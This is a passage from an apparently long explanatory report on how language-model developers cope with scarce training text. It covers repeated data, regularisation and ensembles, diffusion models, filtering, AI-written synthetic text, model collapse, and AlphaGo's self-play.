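Training compute depends on the number of tokens processed, so 40 passes take 2.7 times as much compute as training the same model on 14.9 trillion fresh tokens. Repetition also does little to postpone a shortage. In its forecast, Epoch AI already treats repetition as equivalent to having two to five times as much text. Reaching the ceiling of 16 would multiply that supply by another three to eight. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the increase in one and a half to two and a half years.

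Even that ceiling is optimistic for ordinary training. After too many passes a model overfits, meaning it learns quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, models that made 44 passes began to get worse partway through training. The formula can't show this because D' never falls, and according to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the team left most such runs out when fitting it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rises after too many repeats instead of levelling off. The value of four passes is well supported, but a developer using standard settings shouldn't expect 14.9 trillion effective tokens from 40 passes.

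### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Developers can use regularisation techniques to reduce overfitting, which is when a model fits its training text too closely. One such technique, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers at Stanford University limited themselves to 200 million tokens but let compute grow. With the usual weight decay, their best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, the loss fell as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

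The researchers got better results with ensembles, which are groups of models that start from different random parameters and whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One proposed explanation is that a text often contains several clues to the next word and each model tends to learn only some of them.

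The researchers estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, for which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data. This estimate relies on several extrapolations, each based on the one before. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but they could train a single small model to imitate one. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described this technique, called distillation, in 2015. One distilled model with 300 million parameters kept 83 per cent of the benefit of an ensemble eight times its size.

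In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain why weight decay matters so much. They add an overfitting penalty to the scaling law and find that ten times the usual weight decay cuts this penalty by about 70 per cent.

Nobody has shown publicly that these gains hold at the scale of a leading model. The Stanford researchers trained their from-scratch models on at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Their models were also very large for so little text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times the size that the 20-to-1 rule recommends, and it was trained on eight passes through the data. In the same proportions, 15 trillion tokens would require a model with 105 trillion parameters and about 8 × 10^28 operations, 150 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold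 a year, developers would reach that scale about three years after Grok 4. An ensemble would take several times more compute.

### An open contest with fixed data

Q Labs runs an open contest, called Slowrun, to find out how much such methods can learn from a fixed amount of data. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens for as long as they like, and the model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins.

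Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe Q Labs' own method in *q0*. They first trained eight heavily regularised models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, for 32 passes each over the data, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble was already about ten times as data-efficient as nanochat, a simple open-source training program.

Their new method gets many models out of each training run. Every two passes, the training procedure raises and then lowers the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. The high rate pushes the model towards a different solution, and the low rate lets it settle. The researchers then save a copy. Each later copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. Finally, the researchers use a small set of unseen text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

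The new method was about 12 times as data-efficient as nanochat with the same total of 256 passes, and about 12.9 times with 960 passes. Most of the gain over nanochat therefore came from the regularised ensemble. Average accuracy on three simple tests was 64.4 per cent for that ensemble and 66.0 per cent for the 960-pass version, with a margin of error of about one point on each test. The best result at 256 passes used all 128 saved copies, so predicting a token took 128 times as much computation as with a single model. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the copies into one model but did not try it.

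### Do diffusion models learn more from repetition?

Developers can also get more from repeated text by changing the prediction task on every pass. To train a diffusion language model, they hide a random selection of a passage's tokens each time, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the text on both sides. An ordinary language model predicts only the next token, so a passage of L tokens gives it about L different problems. The same passage has 2^L possible selections of hidden tokens, although the model would learn much the same thing from many of them.

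Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. On the largest dataset, ordinary models did best after 50 passes and diffusion models after 500. The researchers put R* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones. By the formula, 100 passes over one trillion tokens would then be as useful to a diffusion model as 91 trillion fresh tokens. But earlier studies found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times the compute of ordinary models when the text is all new.

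The practical gain looks smaller in Ni, Liu and colleagues' *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). A diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens did about as well as an ordinary language model trained on 1.5 billion. When text was plentiful, the advantage disappeared within the length of the training runs.

Even a threefold saving may overstate diffusion's advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for every model, the standard setting, which the Stanford researchers found far too low for repeated text. Gao, Luo and colleagues gave ordinary models better regularisation in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025). They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests.

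| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.83% |
| Ordinary, with random input tokens hidden | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Ordinary, with five times the usual weight decay | 49.95% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout | 51.30% |

Hiding input tokens gave an ordinary model nearly all of diffusion's advantage. Stronger weight decay beat diffusion, and so did dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step. Ni and colleagues had found that this kind of noise helps ordinary models but doesn't close the gap. The results may differ because text was scarcer in many of Ni and colleagues' experiments, which had about one distinct token per parameter, compared with five in Gao and colleagues' work. Either way, part of diffusion's apparent advantage came from weaknesses in how researchers had been training ordinary models.

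A model can also be trained on both objectives. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), a model trained this way overfit when it made more than 32 passes over the data with next-token prediction, and learned too little when it made fewer than eight.

### What filtering gains and costs

Developers can also get more from each token by choosing better text. They often use a small model called a quality classifier. People or a large language model first rate a sample of web pages, and the classifier learns which kinds of wording go with high ratings. It then scores every page in the collection, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. The selection depends on what the raters liked. For example, a classifier trained on textbooks may give good dialogue a low score.

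Muennighoff and colleagues tested a similar filter that needs no ratings. They used a model trained on Wikipedia to measure how predictable each page was, and kept the most predictable quarter. This cut 178 billion tokens to 44 billion, so training on 84 billion tokens took nearly two passes. The resulting model still scored better on a set of 19 language tasks than one trained on unfiltered text. Removing overlapping passages left only 21 billion tokens, so training took four passes, and scores did not improve. They recommend saving such filters for noisy datasets. In the same experiments, they could replace up to half of the training text with computer code without lowering the language scores, which is another way to make up for a shortage of text.

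Ni and colleagues compared low-, medium- and high-quality text from the same collection and also found that better text improved both kinds of model. The high-quality text gave the best test scores, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest loss on ordinary web pages. A developer who chooses a filter by that loss could therefore miss the one that gives the best test scores.

Filtering improves a developer's text by discarding most of it, so the best filter depends on how much training the developer can do. Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of 100 trillion tokens. A run that processes 20 trillion tokens then makes two passes over the filtered text. By the formula, these are equivalent to 19.7 trillion fresh tokens, so filtering helps even if the selected text is only slightly better than average.

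Now suppose the run processes 400 trillion tokens. The filtered text would need 40 passes and be worth at most 149 trillion new tokens, while four passes over the whole collection would be worth 372 trillion. Filtering would help only if the model learned at least 2.5 times as much from a selected token as from an average one. As compute grows, developers therefore have a reason to stop filtering out some lower-quality pages.

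### How much language does a child need?

Hinton compared brains and networks over a whole lifetime, but people learn to speak early in life. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, limits entrants to 100 million words because children hear fewer than that by the age of 13.

That is about 133 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. Slowrun's entrants train on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is already within the amount a child gets. Their best published method needs a thirteenth of the data that a simple recipe does, a small saving compared with the 100,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and a child.

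Children prove that a learner can become fluent with very little language, but not that text alone would be enough. A child also sees what people are talking about, asks questions and finds out what happens when someone misunderstands. Children born blind learn to speak too, so sight can't be essential, but they still have touch, movement and conversation.

Children may also start with an advantage from evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which could store at most about 750 megabytes, roughly the size of 190 million tokens of plain text. That is far too small to hold what a model learns from the web, but it might be enough to describe a very good way of learning.

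The child and the model in this comparison also have different kinds of knowledge. A 13-year-old can hold a conversation but can't explain contract law, write working code in ten programming languages or summarise the research on a rare disease. Some of the extra text gives the model this breadth, and no learning method could recover a fact that appears nowhere in its data. So we can't infer from the factor of 100,000 how much text a better method would save on the tasks people use chatbots for.

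### Could automated research find a better way to learn?

AI systems might find that method themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. The paper considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each software improvement helps them make the next one sooner, while the supply of chips grows slowly.

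Forethought agrees that present methods would need huge numbers of examples of every job. But automated researchers could look for a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, which human learning shows is possible. The researchers could reuse the same dataset in every experiment, so their search would not need ever more data. Once they had the method, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience of each job.

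Forethought expects a learning method discovered on computer tasks to work elsewhere, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both. However, these examples were chosen after they had succeeded. AlphaZero's method depends on rules that determine who won, and most jobs have no such rules.

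Forethought identifies two ways in which a lack of data would slow the explosion. When AI invents a new technique, there will be no human-written tutorials, forum answers or code to learn it from. Once AI is better than the best human experts, developers can't improve its data by hiring those experts, so AI will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the explosion takes.

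It argues that progress would still accelerate because the handicap is about the same at every step. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 per cent handicap makes them 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, but the handicap might grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about. If it multiplied the original times by 1, 2 and 4, each improvement would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought replies that better learning methods would remove much of the handicap over time.

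The argument therefore depends on whether automated research can find far more sample-efficient methods. Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, and whether that of training from scratch will ever match people's. It puts more hope in a combination of approaches, including models that learn while they work, without changing their parameters. It also admits that better data may account for much of the measured progress in software. Patel and Han's results support that suspicion, since better datasets improved efficiency about three times as much as better models did.

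Prime Intellect, an AI company, entered AI agents in a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped working, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but sometimes spent hours on the same few settings.

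This is less discouraging for Forethought than it sounds, because much of the recent progress on limited data came from the kind of work the agents did well. Weight decay, ensembles and distillation are old techniques, and researchers gained a great deal by increasing weight decay thirtyfold and combining it with the other two. Agents could probably find more improvements like these. But nothing in the results so far suggests that tuning alone will bring a model anywhere near a child's sample efficiency, so Forethought's case still depends on agents that can have original ideas.

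Today's data-saving methods use much more compute. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments with 100 million tokens, repeating the text and enlarging the model cut the loss by more than half, but the best results took about 7,000 times the compute of a single efficient pass. In a software intelligence explosion, compute is the resource that grows slowly. Forethought treats a shortage of compute as a separate problem and accepts that it could "very plausibly" prevent the explosion. Automated researchers could overcome the data shortage only by worsening the compute shortage, unless they find a method that saves both.

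## Can text written by AI replace human text?

Text written by AI can replace some of the human text a model learns from, but not all of it. In the largest comparison described here, the best mixtures were about one third AI-written. Such text is a form of synthetic data, which is training data that comes from a model or simulation instead of people or measurement. Rewriting a page gives a model slightly different text on each pass, instead of the same text again. Critics doubt that a model can write anything useful that it did not already learn from people, and they warn that quality may decay when each model learns from the previous one's output.

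### Four ways to make synthetic text

In rephrasing, a developer has a language model rewrite human-written web pages, then trains a new model on the results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of rephrasing, one that turned each page into clear prose in the style of Wikipedia and one that turned it into questions and answers.

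Suppose someone writes on a forum that vinegar removes limescale from a kettle, and the page also contains advertisements and spelling mistakes. A model could rewrite the page as a clean sentence stating this fact, or as a question about how to remove limescale, followed by the answer. In both versions the fact comes from the person who wrote the post, while the model supplies the wording and any errors it makes.

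To generate textbook-style material, the developer gives the model only a topic. Kang and colleagues picked keywords at random from web pages and had a model write chapters of about 450 tokens on them for various audiences, often with exercises. The keywords vary the subjects, but the information comes from the model's own parameters, so nothing in the prompt corrects a factual error. Microsoft pioneered this approach with its Phi models, and its researchers acknowledge that it can make a model trained on such text less accurate on facts and more likely to invent them.

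Expanding a small corpus is useful when a developer has only a few documents on a subject, such as the manuals for one machine. A model lists the parts, people and ideas in the documents, then writes a passage about how each pair is related. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, so a few documents can produce a lot of text. The passages spell out connections that the manuals imply but don't state, and the model fills in the rest from its general knowledge.

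Simply rephrasing text seems to stop helping sooner. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by other researchers that models stopped improving early when they continued training on rephrased text. Starting from a large and varied collection of text should help. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that turns ordinary pretraining documents into synthetic data, and tests it on mathematical reasoning.

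A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model answers a large set of questions, often showing its working, and the weaker one learns to produce the same answers. The weaker model thereby gains information that the stronger one learned from text, human ratings or reinforcement learning that the weaker one never had. The method therefore works well for a company that is behind, but the company with the best model has no stronger model to copy.

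### Can a model add information it lacks?

Information theory supports the objection that a model can't write down what it doesn't know. Let W be the state of the world, X the human text that a model learned from, and Y the text it then writes. Y depends on the world only through X, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

No matter how a model rewrites its training text, the result can't contain more information about the world than the original did.

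But the theorem doesn't account for how hard the information is to learn. A large number determines its own prime factors, yet a student who is told the factors learns them much sooner than one who must work them out. Rephrasing can help in the same way, by moving a fact from a cluttered page into a sentence that a model can learn from easily.

The theorem also compares the synthetic text with everything the generating model has read, but the new model may have read much less. And it assumes that nothing else influences the text. If a person or a program discards wrong answers, each rejection adds information about which answers are right. Developers use this kind of filtering most in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically.

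One experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that when AI rephrases text, making it easier to learn from matters more than adding knowledge. They had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training data than the 3-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model stores far more knowledge than either, but its question-and-answer text was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. However, the new models trained on only 5 billion tokens, which may be too few for them to learn the rarer facts that only a large model contains.

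### How much synthetic text helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two, and measured each model's loss on human writing from a range of sources. The table gives the results for models with 1 billion parameters at increasing amounts of training text.

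| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No clear improvement |
| One third or two thirds rephrased | Clearly better |
| All textbook-style | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbook-style | Worse |
| One third textbook-style | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best result came from a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text. At large training budgets, a model trained on this mix reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as one trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone did not give this speedup.

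In a further search with about 400 models, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30 per cent. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 per cent in the smallest runs towards 30 per cent in larger ones. For textbook-style text, it was below 5 per cent in small runs, though larger runs could use more. The search included no shares between 20 and 50 per cent, so the figure of 30 per cent is approximate.

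The reason mixtures work so well is less clear. Rewriting narrows the vocabulary slightly, and a model does badly on words it has rarely seen, including the Danish and Turkish words in the test text. Adding human text restores those words. But web text alone had the widest vocabulary and most closely matched the test text, and models trained on it still did worse than those trained on mixtures. Kang and colleagues conclude only that there is some trade-off between quality and variety.

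These results probably overstate what a leading developer would gain. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, and Kang and colleagues liken Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering, so a developer who already filters text well has less to gain from rewriting it. The benefit of synthetic text also seemed to shrink as models grew, and the largest model in the study was less than a hundredth the size of the largest Llama 3 model.

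Generating training text also takes compute, which a count of training tokens leaves out. Per parameter, generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes the text, generating each token therefore takes more than twice as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on it. For a 400-billion-parameter model, generating the text adds only about 1 per cent to the training compute, so the extra compute is no obstacle at the scale where a data shortage would matter.

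The effect on the shortage depends on whether the speed-up holds at that scale. If synthetic text only added to the quantity, making it a third of the training data would stretch the human stock 1.5 times as far. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay the date when developers have used all the human text by less than six months. If the speed-up held and developers needed only a fifth to a tenth as much text, the delay would be 1.8 to 2.6 years.

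Companies already use synthetic text on a large scale. Meta trained Llama 4, released in 2025, on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …*, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic pretraining collection of about 10 trillion. Nvidia's collection is two thirds as large as all the text Meta used for Llama 3. These figures don't measure how much worse the models would have been without synthetic text.

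### What happens when models learn from models

Kang and colleagues tested a single round, in which one model writes text and another trains on it. The greater worry is what happens over many rounds, as AI-written pages fill the web and later models train on them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of this problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. They defined model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually much less variety.

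The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

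In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept none of the original articles after the first generation, and the models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. In another, they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, and the decline was minor. The most famous example used a prompt about medieval church towers. The first model answered with a muddled passage about church architecture, and the ninth-generation model answered with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

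The way the models generated text probably made things worse. They used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unusual wording was under-represented from the start. But the researchers ruled out repetition as the cause, because penalising the models for repeating themselves made later generations do even worse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that the decline in this experiment did not continue indefinitely. In the 2023 version of the paper that reported the experiment, the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, an increase in loss of 0.12 to 0.41. This is far from a total breakdown, but it is more than four times the predicted gap in loss between Gopher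 and Chinchilla. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

### The simplest case

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show why variety disappears. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. We calculate their mean and their variance, dividing the sum of squared distances from the mean by 100. Then we draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, throw away the old ones and repeat.

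On average, the squared distance of the numbers from the true mean is 1. But the calculation uses the numbers' own mean, which is always at least as close to them. The difference averages 1/n, so the expected variance after one round is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. Every round multiplies it by the same factor:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t

| Rounds | 100 samples a round | 10,000 samples a round |
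|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.905 |

After 100 rounds, only about 37 per cent of the variance is left, even though each fit was good. The centre of the curve also drifts at random as each round copies the errors of the last, and by then it has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually falls to zero with probability 1. Both results hold because the expected variance is an average over all possible runs, and a few runs with very large variance keep that average at 1 while most runs shrink. Random ups and downs shrink most runs because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance.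 With 100 samples a round, a typical run has about 36 per cent of its variance left after 100 rounds. Dividing by n adds the bias to this shrinkage and leaves about 13 per cent.

Rare facts vanish in much the same way. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million pages. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, and the next model trains only on those pages, it can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

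The table also shows how much dataset size matters. Schaeffer and colleagues analyze a simple model of this kind with a fixed list of possible outcomes. They calculate that the expected number of generations before only one outcome is left is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by the variety of the original data. For datasets as large as the web, they estimate that this would take trillions of generations. Total collapse is therefore not a practical threat in that model, but rare facts would disappear long before that point.

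### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing human data

In the bell-curve example, each round discards all earlier data. In practice, the web's existing text remains available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when synthetic text is added to the original. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote as much text as the original collection held. The loss rose from round to round when this new text replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the earlier text and added the new text to it.

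They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round of synthetic data adds new noise. If each round replaces the last, the noise accumulates in full, and the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

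1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. In a third arrangement, each round replaces all earlier data with a synthetic dataset that grows by the same amount every time. Its error grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit.

| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
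| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.645 |

Real data make up a shrinking share of the accumulated data, 1 per cent after 100 rounds, yet the error stays bounded. In the regression, endless accumulation still leaves the error up to 64 per cent higher than training once on real data.

The experiments have weaknesses too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" children's stories, so that test used no human text, and simple stories contain few rare facts to lose. In a separate test on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared, which looks like early collapse as Shumailov and colleagues define it.

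Later theory makes the conditions for collapse more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions and given enough samples, a common method of fitting models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. With no real data, the synthetic datasets may have to grow very fast to prevent collapse. In one example in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), every fit has a small bias, and the number of samples must grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. The tenth round would then need more than 100 times as much data as the first.

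A model can even learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. It finds that a model collapses only if its data can be traced back to a model with no stable source, as in a loop that no reliable data enters. If one model learns from stable sources and a second learns only from the first, neither collapses. This is the situation when a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's answers.

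### Can one real data point prevent collapse?

In May 2026, the journal Physical Review Letters published a study that seemed to offer a cure requiring very little real data. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who co-wrote the study, told Live Science in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* that a single real data point can prevent collapse even if AI produced all the rest. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) makes the broader claim that one data point could be enough "in all cases".

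The 2025 preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi) gives a sound but modest mathematical result about exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. A model that repeatedly learns a coin's chance of heads from only its own simulated tosses ends up predicting all heads or all tails. Adding one real toss to the simulated ones prevents this, but the model needs a new one in every round.

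Preventing collapse also doesn't make the model accurate. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at a given setting of its parameter is proportional to

e^(−2mD)

where m is the number of real data points in each round and D measures how far that setting is from the truth. Worked out for a fair coin with one real toss a round, the formula makes every chance of heads from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The model no longer gets stuck on one answer, but it has learned almost nothing about the coin. With 10 real tosses a round, its estimate is typically wrong by about 11 percentage points, and with 100 by about 3.5. More simulated tosses don't help.

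A language model has to learn millions of separate facts, and one real sentence per training round can't preserve them all. Jangjoo and colleagues say that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the models they studied. They offer the work as a starting point and have yet to test it on larger models. They also found that, even among simple models, regularisation can prevent collapse without any real data in some but not in others.

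The result has some bearing on Hinton's proposal that a reasoning model could improve without more external data, because a model that only refits its own output amplifies its initial biases. But the result doesn't rule out his proposal, since Hinton's model would look for contradictions, which the coin model never does.

### Training that ignores what a model finds obvious

Another proposal is to change how models are trained. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports a study in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence whose method lets models train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. The method and figure match those in *ForTIFAI*, a 2025 preprint by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues.

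The new method, called truncated cross-entropy, relies on the idea that models assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves. Training skips any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 90 per cent. This gives rare wording more influence relative to predictable wording.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested this on two models with about 1 billion parameters each, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a fresh batch of real text. By the last stage, about a sixth of the text was real. They counted a model as failed when it scored below 75 per cent on questions about the oldest batch, where guessing would score 50. With ordinary training, the Llama model failed between the first and second rewriting. With the new method,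 it lasted three rewritings.

The figure of 2.3 therefore describes how many rounds of copying a model withstood, not whether it could handle a 2.3 times larger share of synthetic text. The preprint's conclusion gives 1.7 instead. Its broader tests are less impressive. The average score of the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text fell from 65.9 to 59.4 per cent with ordinary training, and from 67.8 to 61.1 per cent with the new method. Scores were higher throughout with the new method, but they fell just as much. It may only be a slightly better way to train small models on small datasets.

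### Do researchers mean the same thing by collapse?

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some refer to a rise in a model's average error, which may be slight, catastrophic or unlimited. Others refer to changes in the model's output, such as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases or the appearance of things that were never in the real data. Another counts any change in the scaling law, such as extra data starting to help less.

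Whether a result counts as collapse therefore depends on the definition used. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same chart because the error had stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition of collapse.

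Some researchers reported that as little as 1 per cent synthetic data causes collapse, while Kang and colleagues found that 33 per cent speeds up training. Definitions also help to explain this difference. The 1 per cent result came from theory and from a small model trained on stories. Kang and colleagues used far more text and several kinds of synthetic data. Training on rephrased text showed no sign of harm, but they say that training on textbook-style text, which was not based on human documents, did show the pattern that collapse theory predicts.

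Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep their human data, filter it better each year and add to it. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how fast. Two of the four also worked on the accumulation study, so their assessment of it is not independent. Even so, Live Science reports that no AI system in use has collapsed, and leading companies already have copies of the web from before chatbots. According to The Next Web, some have also been buying second-hand books to get text written before 2022.

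A model that loses knowledge of an uncommon disease or a minority dialect may keep the same average score on a general test, because few of the questions cover them. Developers who want to detect early model collapse therefore need to test rare knowledge specifically.

### Is synthetic data "a big mistake"?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding reinforcement learning, objects to synthetic data for a different reason. According to The Next Web, he said in August 2026 on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital that turning to synthetic data was "just a big mistake".

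Sutton argued that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds, and that the world is so complex that any simulation of it is tiny by comparison, so data generated from one must leave things out. Someone also has to decide which data to generate, and he thinks this lets back in the human judgement that his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* warned against building into AI systems. He wants systems to learn from experience instead, by acting and observing the results. He had a stake in the argument, since he had just left another company to start his own laboratory.

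His first point is strong where a model has to invent its material. If a developer uses a model to write a thousand conversations with anxious patients, they will reflect only what the model has already learned about how such patients talk, so the developer won't find out from them if real patients behave differently.

Most of the measured benefit of AI-written text comes from rephrasing pages that people wrote, so that models can learn from them more easily. This doesn't involve simulating a mind or a world. The Next Web makes a similar point about mathematics and code, where developers don't have to trust the model that wrote the answers because a computer can check them. Sutton's worry about human judgement also applies to human text, because developers already decide which pages to keep.

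This answer supports using synthetic text to get more out of what people have recorded. It doesn't refute Sutton's main point, because rephrasing can't give a model information that nobody has written down.

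## Can AI make its own data by play, reasoning and experience?

Hinton argues that a language model could make its own data, and he bases this on what happened in the game of Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built its program AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could pick the expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win instead of to imitate. The new version beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of their games.

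Self-play also solved a data shortage in the development of AlphaGo, which needed a second network to predict the winner from any position. When the researchers trained this network on human games, it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the games it had learned from and 0.37 on others. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so an archive contains far fewer independent examples than positions. The researchers then generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play. After training on these, the network's two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

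AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

### Learning Go without human games

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random moves. For any position, its network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which lines to explore. This search produces better move probabilities than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to match those probabilities more closely and to better predict the game's actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

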